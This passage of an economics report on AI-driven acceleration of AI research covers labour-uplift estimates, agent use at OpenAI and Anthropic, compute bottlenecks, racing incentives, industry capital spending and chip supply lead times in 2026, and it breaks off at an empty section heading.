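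Cotra first separates software from chips. Training compute kept growing at its usual pace, so software progress must account for the whole acceleration. If software normally supplies a share w of the growth in effective compute, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 1 + 1/w times as fast as usual. This multiple is 3 if w is a half and 2.5 if w is two thirds, which matches the range she gives. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

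Cotra next accounts for experiments, using a Cobb–Douglas function (σ = 1) that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Cotra's last step is to adjust the range of 4 to 9 upwards to "maybe" 10, because ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

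The size of that adjustment depends heavily on how long the acceleration has lasted. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, r is 1.4, and software now improves 2.5 times as fast as before. The required labour uplift is about 6 at the start. After three months, software is about 1.5 times as efficient as it would have been, and the required uplift is about 11. The required uplift reaches about 20 after six months and over 60 after a year. Since AI's help grew gradually, an uplift near 10 is reasonable, but so is one near 20. The required uplift would rise more slowly if better software also let the company run more experiments on the same chips.

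The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a doubled overall pace and software progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast. It leaves out the adjustment for new ideas getting harder to find.

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Equal weights and σ = 1, as Cotra assumes | 6 to 9 |
| AI caused only 80% of the acceleration | 5 to 7 |
| Overall pace rose 1.4 times instead of 2 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
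| Overall pace rose 3 times instead of 2 | 16 to 25 |
| Compute has a weight of two thirds | 16 to 27 |
| σ = 0.71 | 11 to 22 |
| σ = 0.5 | no amount is enough |

Labour uplift is larger than the gain in overall progress under every assumption in the table, but how much larger is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, and that range alone implies a labour uplift anywhere from about 2 to 25.

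Cotra makes two further assumptions that are not in the table. She treats faster growth on the AECI as faster growth in effective compute. If Anthropic used AI mainly to produce training material for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, scores could rise quickly with a much smaller improvement in general efficiency. She also assumes that the human workforce grew at about its old rate. If Anthropic hired faster than before, people supplied some of the extra labour.

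Ten times the labour here means researchers working ten times as fast, as if they lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, in Cotra's comparison. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees report an uplift of about 12 times from the best internal model, close to her own estimate. This match adds little support for her estimate, because the employees' figure came from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Employees answering such a poll may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps them most.

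### What eight times as much code implies

Researchers can also estimate labour uplift from the amount of code merged, without relying on benchmarks. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that this implies a labour uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics, but no second person did.

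Coding is only part of research. Suppose it takes half of a researcher's time, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend all day on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. There would be no reason to write eight times as much, because most of it would go unused.

So either extra code can partly replace other kinds of work, or AI has sped up the other work as well. If coding takes half of the researcher's time and σ between coding and everything else is 1, eight times the code produces √8, or about 2.8, times the research output. If σ is 0.5, output rises about 2.7 times. The multiple approaches 2 only as σ approaches zero.

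The share of time initially spent on coding affects the uplift more than σ does. If coding took only a quarter of the time, the same calculation with σ at 1 gives an uplift of about 1.7. Kwa also assumes that each line is as good and as compact as before. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the true increase in code is fourfold and the uplift in the first example falls to 2.

Another objection came from a commenter on Kwa's analysis, whose team can test many more product ideas with AI but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa's models assume that researchers write code because it is worth the time it takes. But when code takes almost no time to write, people also write it for ideas that are unlikely to succeed, so code and tests can increase while useful results barely do.

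An uplift of 2 would be too small to explain METR's main estimate. With σ = 1 and equal weights, it would make software progress 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Kwa's figure is a lower bound, so it is equally consistent with Cotra's figure and with METR's lowest estimates.

### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used over $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

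If a day of agent work were as useful as a day of human work, OpenAI's research labour would be 4.1 times what its people supply alone. Agent work appears to be less useful than that. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed someone to intervene at least once. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

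Agents reduced some delays. OpenAI's researchers used to wait for specialists to help them fix broken experiments. As agents took over this troubleshooting, posts in one of the main internal help channels declined, and one team stopped holding help sessions so that it could work on other improvements.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI interprets this figure cautiously because its computing power grew a great deal over the same period. More chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents, and the count does not measure how much researchers learned from each one.

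OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* paper (18 November 2026) examined where agents remain unreliable. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Top researchers' use of agents had reached $23,000 a day.

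The weak-link argument predicts such uneven results. If a project were half run checks and half inference code, and people had to redo whatever the agents failed at, people would still do 48% of the original work. Eliminating the agents' failures on run checks would lower that share to about 38%, while halving their failures on inference code would lower it to 29%. The average success rate can therefore rise quickly without much effect on the slowest part of the work.

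### Which constraint the data point to

To show that an input is the bottleneck, a company would have to change it, hold the others steady and measure the effect on the pace of progress. Safety restrictions at OpenAI came close to such a test in August, for one use of chips. On 7 August the company limited its Astra model to more secure research computers, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

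OpenAI's researchers quickly found other work for the chips, many of which would have stood idle if the company had owned more than it could use. Compute therefore probably had a shadow price above zero, meaning that additional compute would have been worth something to OpenAI. The episode doesn't show how high that price was, because researchers have every reason to use chips their company has already paid for, even for experiments of little value.

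Labour was a constraint too, at least until recently. Anthropic's researchers skipped experiments that would have taken too long to implement, and OpenAI's researchers waited for technical help. If chips alone had limited research, removing those delays would have lengthened the queues for chips and added hardly any experiments.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. An input could still be limiting the pace of research today, as long as it grows fast enough to let the pace increase. METR's finding is therefore compatible with OpenAI's expectation that compute will become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

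The data are some evidence against the strictest version of the compute cap. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the cap is 2, but a doubling of overall progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A cap of 6 or 1,000 would fit the data equally well. If Anthropic's overall pace rose by only 1.4 times, a cap of 2 would fit too.

On this evidence, no single input is the bottleneck. Easier coding raised the number of experiments, chips remained valuable, and people still made the main decisions, so each of the three probably limits the pace of research to some degree. Their relative importance may already have changed a lot. If Cotra's tenfold uplift is right and labour and compute combine as she assumes, one more chip adds about three times as much to research as it would without AI's help.

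## Why the new bottleneck attracts investment

If a chip adds three times as much to research as it would without AI's help, its owner has a reason to buy more chips. The argument that scarce compute will therefore draw in money has three premises:

1. Abundant research labour makes another unit of compute more productive.
2. Faster progress is worth money to the company that achieves it.
3. Investors can capture enough of that value to earn a return, and can raise the money to begin with.

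If any of these fails, compute could limit research and still attract little investment.

### What abundant labour does to the value of a chip

Start with one unit each of labour and compute, with equal weights, so that research output Y is 1. The marginal product of compute, meaning the extra research that a little more compute K would bring, is

½ × (Y/K)^(1−ρ)

which is a half at the start. Now multiply labour by 100 and keep the chips fixed. With ρ at −0.2, the cautious end of Forethought's range, output rises to 6.0 and the marginal product of compute rises 8.6 times. The marginal product of labour falls to about 3% of its old level. If the company paid each input according to what its last unit adds, compute's share of the payments would go from 50% to about 72%.

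The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, the elasticity of substitution.

| ρ | σ | Value of one more chip, compared with before | Compute's share of the return | Value of one more researcher, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | unchanged | 1% | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 times | 9% | 55% |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 10 times | 50% | 10% |
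| −0.2 | 0.83 | 8.6 times | 72% | 3% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.9 times | 99% | 0.04% |
| far below −1 | near 0 | about 2 times | nearly 100% | almost nothing |

Abundant labour can make chips more valuable even if compute isn't a strict bottleneck. A chip's value rises most when σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is close to 1, where extra labour keeps raising output without a cap. When σ is 0.5, compute earns 99% of the return, but a chip's value rises less because the abundant labour has barely raised output. When σ is very high, labour can do whatever chips do, so nobody needs to pay more for a chip.

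With equal weights, the value of a chip rises about fourfold if σ is 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate, and about doubles if σ is near zero, their lower one. The premise is therefore fairly robust to the dispute over σ.

The size of the rise is less certain. If σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two thirds, a chip becomes 4.6 times as valuable instead of 10 times. The table also measures research effort rather than progress. If researchers often duplicate one another's work (λ = 0.5), the table's 8.6 becomes 3.5, because extra effort adds less when there is already a lot of it.

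Companies set budgets in dollars, so the return on a research dollar matters as well. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives a formula for this return when machines do some research tasks and people do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and AI does half of them at a hundredth of the human cost, each dollar buys 3.3 times as much progress, although the Baumol effect leaves AI only 9% of the budget. In an AI company, the slower tasks that take up the rest of the budget may include experiments.

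Benjamin Jones assumes that the research team can buy more of any input at the going price. That is reasonable for one laboratory, but if every AI company wants more chips at once, they bid up the price. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects the price of compute to move towards the value of the work done by the last AI worker added. In spring 2026, when he wrote, an Nvidia H100 rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers as able as OpenAI's GPT-5. Each worker therefore cost about 20 cents an hour, while he puts typical white-collar pay in the US at about $50 an hour. GPT-5 could not do most white-collar jobs unaided, so the comparison shows how far prices might rise if AI workers became as good as people.

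Compute prices show some signs of such a rise. Compute usually gets about 30% cheaper each year, but Todd reports that it became 30% more expensive in four months, though he wasn't sure whether this was a blip. In the autumn Anthropic was still paying a premium for chips it could use soon. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors that compute cost significantly more under short-term commitments than under multi-year deals. Neither fact shows that research caused the scarcity, because AI companies also use the same chips to serve customers.

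### Races and the value of being first

Faster research is worth most to a company when a small lead brings a large reward. This happens in what economists call "winner-take-most" markets, where the best or earliest seller gets most of the profit.

If three equal companies compete for a market worth $600 billion, and each company's chance of winning is proportional to its research effort, each has a one-in-three chance, worth $200 billion. If one of them doubles its effort by spending $60 billion on chips, its chance rises to one in two, worth $300 billion, and it comes out $40 billion ahead. Its rivals then have the same reason to spend. Once all three have done so, each is back to a one-in-three chance and is $60 billion worse off than at the start. But no company can safely hold back, because one that does so while the other two spend has only a one-in-five chance, worth $120 billion,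 compared with the $140 billion it would have after spending.

A race can therefore draw in more money than faster progress is worth to the industry as a whole. In the example, the $180 billion buys none of the companies an advantage, though customers may get better products sooner.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) builds on a long economic literature about patent races and adds the risk that moving too fast causes a catastrophe. In the model, three companies divide their compute between customers, safety and capability research. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If a common rule set the research share at the level best for the three companies as a group, they would take 69 months. Gan calculates that impatience and the fact that each company bears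 only part of the danger it creates together account for less than a tenth of the incentive needed to explain the racing speed, so the rest must come from the contest for the prize.

For that result, Gan sets the racing motive at whatever strength makes companies use half their compute for research, so the result doesn't measure how strong the motive actually is. The stock of chips also grows at a fixed rate in the model, so the race affects how companies use their chips but not how many they buy.

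It is unclear whether AI is a winner-take-most market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Whitfill and Wu quote, has argued that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems help build their successors. Chan and colleagues also think automating AI R&D would give a company a major competitive edge. Leads have not yet reinforced themselves in the way Amodei describes, and the record so far suggests they are temporary. OpenAI was well ahead in revenue until Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, caught up in 2026. Even a lead of a few months could still be worth paying for, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year.

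### The objection that most of AI's value lies outside research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that people overrate research as a source of AI's value, and that most of the value will come from automating ordinary work. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this view with the usual story, in which an intelligence explosion comes first and an industrial explosion follows.

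Their main evidence comes from US growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. Privately funded R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and publicly funded R&D about as much, so research accounted for about a fifth of the growth. Investment in machines and buildings accounted for about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a technology that can replace either has a much larger market outside research.

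They add that most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that pays for it, which weakens the incentive to use AI for research at all. Of their arguments, this one bears most directly on the second premise.

They consider the objection that these figures understate the effect of research. Even if R&D caused all the productivity growth that extra capital does not explain, they calculate that 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%. Adding 1% more capital would raise output by about the same amount, and 1% more labour would raise it by about twice as much.

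The figures describe research in general, but an AI company is an unusual case because its research produces the models that would automate ordinary work. The larger the market for broad automation, the more a better model is worth to its developer. The objection therefore supports the premise, as long as the developer can charge for the improvement.

If serving customers earns more per chip than research does, companies will use most of their new chips for customers. Money would flow into chips because AI is useful in offices, and experiments would get the remaining capacity. Investment could then grow quickly without doing much to relieve the bottleneck in research.

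The companies' own explanations are consistent with this. In October Amazon told investors that it was building capacity for cloud customers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts how often the largest spenders mention superintelligence when they report their results, and finds no mentions from Amazon or Google.

Another part of the objection has held up less well. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research, partly because much research is physical. They judged that only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks need only abstract reasoning. But AI research involves little laboratory work, and AI companies have been automating it unusually fast.

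### Who keeps the gains

An investor earns a return only if competitors don't copy the improvement too soon. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, so after a year a company would have between a quarter and a half of its lead left. It also notes that business customers find it costly to switch suppliers, so a company can keep some of the revenue after rivals have caught up.

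Faster imitation would weaken the incentive to race. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and there would be no race. Real open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, appear with a delay and leave out much of what their developers know, so they weaken the incentive only partly.

Competition also lowers prices. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still grew by about $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than it would have grown without the cuts. Lower prices pass part of the benefit of faster research to customers, though they can still be good business if they attract enough extra use.

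When a rival copies a model, the developer's chips hold their value better than the model does, because the developer can use them to train or run the next one. Google expects its servers to last six years, several times as long as a benchmark lead lasts. An investor in computing capacity therefore doesn't need to know which AI company will win, as long as some company still wants the chips.

When compute is the scarce input, its owners can charge AI developers more for it and may capture much of the value that faster research creates. Anthropic's costs rose 65% between the second and third quarters while its revenue rose 47%, and the company attributed its operating loss mainly to expensive short-term compute. Higher compute prices therefore strengthen the incentive to build data centres and weaken the incentive to run an AI laboratory that rents them.

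### What companies were spending in late 2026

On 2 November, Anthropic updated its filing for a public share sale. Nolan reports that it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the previous quarter. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares, so it is a poor measure of the business's performance. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, the company had a margin of 15%, down from 19%.

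In the filing, Anthropic commits to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. This excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for compute (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep lending.

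The largest cloud companies are spending even more each year. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures for their capital spending, in billions of dollars. The figures cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, though most of the money goes to computing.

| Company | Spent in third quarter | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|
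| Amazon | 79 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45 | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 35 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | at least 640 | 720–740 |

Their combined spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70% to $62 billion over the year to September, and it was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta. These companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits, but in 2025 the Bank of England already expected outside investors to finance about half of the AI build-out, mostly with debt (*Financial Stability Report*, 2025).

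A year later, the Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It also estimated their total debts and other commitments, including leases and guarantees, at just over $4 trillion. The Bank's group is slightly wider than the four companies in the table. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) also lists Oracle and SpaceX.

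The form of the borrowing partly worries the Bank of England, whose *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes it as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that one company may finance a project, supply it with equipment and buy its services. If customers spend less on AI than expected, that company could lose its investment, its sales and its supplier at the same time. Such links also make it hard for lenders to see who would bear the loss.

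Lenders still lend to AI companies, but EconoTimes reports that weaker AI-related borrowers now pay a larger premium over safe interest rates. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may also be pushing up real interest rates worldwide. Slightly higher rates would do little to discourage companies from buying chips, because chips wear out quickly and interest is a small part of their annual cost. Raising the rate from 5% to 6% adds about 3% to the annual cost of equipment that lasts six years, and about 12% to that of a building that lasts thirty. Suddenly losing access to credit would do far more harm than a small rise in interest rates.

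Shareholders can also limit spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results, though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell about 7% and Microsoft's rose about 4%. Investors had other worries too, including slower growth in Google's search business, so the falls don't clearly show how investors judged AI spending.

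These figures support the third premise for now, because companies have been able to finance an enormous expansion, though a growing share of the money comes from outside the companies. The figures don't yet show that the investment will be profitable. The race example shows how each company's decision to spend could be sensible even if the industry as a whole spends too much, and past investment booms have often ended with heavy losses for investors.

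### Using less of the scarce input

Companies can also respond to scarce compute by learning to use less of it. This is an example of what economists call directed technical change, in which prices and profits influence which technologies people try to improve. High prices reward research that saves a scarce input, while a large market rewards research that makes an abundant input more useful. In the standard theory, the incentive to save the scarce input is stronger when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs, is below 1.

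Abundant AI researchers make it cheaper to develop more efficient software, since that is the kind of work they do. They can also start immediately, while a new data centre takes time to build. Fitzgerald reports that Meta's AI system Muse currently takes a lot of compute to run, but that Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

In the production function, such savings usually increase investment in chips. In the example with 100 times the labour and ρ at −0.2, if better software makes every chip ten times as productive in experiments, each chip becomes about four times as valuable, because there is still plenty of labour to use the extra experiments. Better efficiency lowers the value of a chip only when labour's share of the return is greater than σ. Here labour's share is 28% and σ is 0.83, so compute would have to become much more plentiful before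 that happened.

How greater efficiency changes the number of chips a company needs to serve customers depends on how much use grows as prices fall. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the price of AI to a tenth. If each 1% fall in price raises use by 0.5%, use roughly triples and the company needs about two thirds fewer chips. If each 1% fall raises use by 1.5%, use grows about 32-fold and the company needs about three times as many. Meta seems to expect strong demand, since it raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in the same results.

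Efficiency gains still make investment riskier. If a company borrows to buy chips and competitors then get the same results with a tenth as many, the rent it can charge for them could fall before the debt is due.

### Investing before the bottleneck arrives

Investors who expect AI to take over research have good reason to buy chips beforehand, because a company that waits for proof may end up behind its competitors in the queue. But the more they invest early, the less investment there is left to add once AI does take over.

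Suppose full automation of AI research would justify doubling the world's stock of chips. If nobody sees it coming, the stock doubles afterwards. If investors have already built half of the extra capacity, the stock later grows from 1.5 to 2 times its original size, an increase of only 33%. Research would have more chips from the start, but the surge after automation would be smaller. If automation never came, the industry would have 50% more chips than it needed.

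Uncertainty keeps investors from building everything at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will expand step by step, selling products at each stage to see what the last investment earned before committing to the next. Because they are holding back, they could spend more if AI research visibly speeds up.

AI companies are clearly spending partly in anticipation of future growth. Anthropic's commitments make sense only if it expects to become several times larger. Chan and colleagues note that, as a share of the US economy, leading AI companies are already using more capital than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. It is much harder to tell how much of this spending is a bet on automated research, because growing demand from ordinary customers would justify many of the same purchases.

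The four cloud companies would find it difficult to repeat their recent growth in spending. They spent about $250 billion in 2024 and will spend about $730 billion in 2026, an increase of about 70% a year. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, which would be an increase of about 37%. Even that would require another $270 billion, more than four times their free cash flow over the past year. Higher profits could cover part of the difference, and lenders would have to supply much of the rest.

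In late 2026, both money and supply were limits. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

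## How fast spending turns into computing power

Microsoft was ready to pay, but its suppliers delivered late. How much computing power extra spending brings, and how soon, depends on three properties of supply. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price rises by 1%. It is usually low over a few months and higher over several years, because suppliers need time to build. The lead time is the delay between deciding to pay for capacity and being able to use it.

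Adjustment costs are the extra costs of expanding quickly instead of gradually. Anthropic probably paid such costs in spring 2026, when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by the AI company xAI, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the payment covered only Colossus 1, it would come to $5.70 an hour per H100, nearly three times the usual rent that spring. The real premium is smaller because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

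### Prices rise before quantities

Suppose that over the next few months the supply elasticity of AI chips is 0.2, and AI companies suddenly double their spending on them. Spending is price times quantity, so if spending rises by a factor of S and the elasticity is ε, the price rises by a factor of S^(1/(1+ε)) and the quantity by S^(ε/(1+ε)).

In this case the price rises 78%, but the number of chips sold rises only 12%. If sales started at $100 billion a year, buyers now pay another $100 billion a year. Suppliers spend about $17 billion of that on making the extra chips and keep $83 billion as profit, assuming they expand until one more chip costs as much to make as it sells for. The table shows the effect of doubling spending at other elasticities.

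| Supply elasticity | Price | Number of chips | Share of the extra spending kept as profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.78 times | 1.12 times | 83% |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 50% |
| 5 | 1.12 times | 1.78 times | 17% |

As suppliers get time to build, the market moves down the table. The early profits help to pay for the new factories.

Memory chips followed this pattern in 2026. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, is a leading maker of the memory that AI chips use. James (2026) reports in *Memory maker SK hynix's profit rises 557% amid global shortage* that the company's average selling prices rose about 30% in one quarter. It then forecast that shipments of DRAM, the main kind of working memory, would rise only about 10% in the next quarter. Taken at face value, those figures imply an elasticity of about a third. The true short-run response was probably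 smaller, because some of the extra output must have come from production lines it had planned before the price rise.

By the third quarter, SK Hynix's revenue was 4.3 times its level a year earlier, and its operating margin was 80% (Hsiao, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, 2026). The price of one 32-gigabyte memory kit for home computers also rose, from €114 in 2025 to €579 in October 2026 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Rekordprofit az SK Hynixnél a chiphiány közepette*, 2026).

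C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, told shareholders in June that he would keep prices stable, though it would be a long time before TSMC could meet demand (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). When prices are held stable, a shortage produces a queue instead of a higher price. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple still got most of TSMC's advanced capacity in September, while Amazon was getting more of it. For a company further back in the queue, offering more money may bring almost no more chips, so the supply elasticity it faces can be close to zero. Customers near the front get chips for less than the chips are worth, and some can resell them at a large profit.

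### From moving chips to building factories

A company can get some extra computing power for research by reassigning chips it already has. When OpenAI restricted one of its models to more secure computers in August, its researchers found other work for most of the freed chips within a week. Moving chips from customers to research could be about as quick. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Moving a fifth of the customers' chips would have added a fifth to R&D, and moving all of them would have doubled it. But those chips would have stopped earning revenue, and a company can move each chip only once. Moving chips from final training runs to experiments adds even less. If training takes a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, giving that tenth to experiments increases their compute by 11%.

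Renting is quick if someone else has already installed the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which left plenty to rent. OpenAI alone used 10–15%. If a company with 12% doubled its share by renting, everyone else would have to give up about 14% of their chips. If five companies with a combined 40% all tried to double their shares, everyone else would have to give up two thirds. Renting can therefore help one company quickly without doing much for the industry as a whole.

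Buying new chips takes longer. TSMC makes the main processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, happens about 8 weeks before shipping (Epoch AI). An order therefore takes about four months to manufacture, even if there is a free place on the production line. Installation adds more time. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months from delivery to first use in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year.

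New chips also need a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a data centre takes about 150 days after the roof is finished. It takes longer if the cooling or power equipment is late. The table combines Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of lead times with its November 2026 figure for gigawatt data centres, which use about as much electricity as a million US homes.

| Response | Usual lead time |
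|---|---|
| Moving chips from customers or training runs | days to weeks |
| Renting installed chips | days to weeks |
| Buying chips | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre for 100,000 chips or more | 1–2 years |
| Building a gigawatt data centre | about 2 years |
| Adding a large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Adding equipment to an existing chip factory | about 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

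These waits can overlap. A company can order chips and a power plant while builders pour the foundations, so the total wait depends on the slowest item. If the building takes two years and the power plant three, finishing the building six months early doesn't shorten the wait.

### Which part ran short in 2026

An AI chip needs an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds it data quickly, and the packaging that joins them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging held back production in late 2024 and early 2025 because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were using nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the main constraint during 2025. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

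Processors were easier to get at first than HBM or advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding makers of phones and laptops, whereas almost nobody else was buying the other two.

By 2026 all three were in short supply, but the evidence for memory is strongest. HBM had risen to about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025. SK Hynix's customers were reportedly offering to pay for its new production lines. In October the company predicted that the shortage would last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Acer's chief executive has dismissed the idea that it will last that long. SK Hynix has an interest in predicting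 a long shortage, because worried customers sign longer contracts.

TSMC deliberately held its prices down, so price comparisons alone cannot show which part was the bottleneck. But TSMC was close to its limits. Wei told reporters in June, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang (2026), *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July he called packaging capacity "extremely tight", and outside packaging companies were expanding to help (Wang (2026), *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The next generation of AI chips uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which was also in short supply, so advanced processors could soon replace memory as the scarcest part.

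Electricity seems to have limited where companies could build data centres more than how much they could build. US AI data centres will need 20–30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The upper figure is about 5% of current US generating capacity, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Local shortages can still occur when national capacity is sufficient, and a finished data centre can't be used for research until it is connected to power.

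### How fast computing power has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI did not find this slowdown statistically significant and thinks it may be a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

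Some of this growth needs no extra money, because performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth by 1.49 means spending has grown about 68% a year, close to the 70% by which the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending. If spending stopped growing and performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, each year's purchases would still provide about 1.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

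The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Agent capacity grew faster partly because running an agent depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which has improved especially quickly in newer chips.

In AI research, new chips therefore add to research labour faster than to experiments, which mostly involve training. If AI did all the thinking, a company whose chips improved at these rates could run 4.6 times as many AI researchers but only 2.6 times as many experiments of a given size. With equal weights on labour and compute, its research effort would grow by a factor of about 3.5 if σ (the elasticity of substitution between the two) were 1, but only 2.6 if σ were zero.

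Demand has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) used a different method and estimated that the world's capacity to run a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people wanted was growing about tenfold. The demand figure relies on rough proxies, such as Google's token counts, and doesn't adjust for model size. Even so, the gap helps explain why customers compete with researchers for chips.

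### Testing a forecast of longer waits

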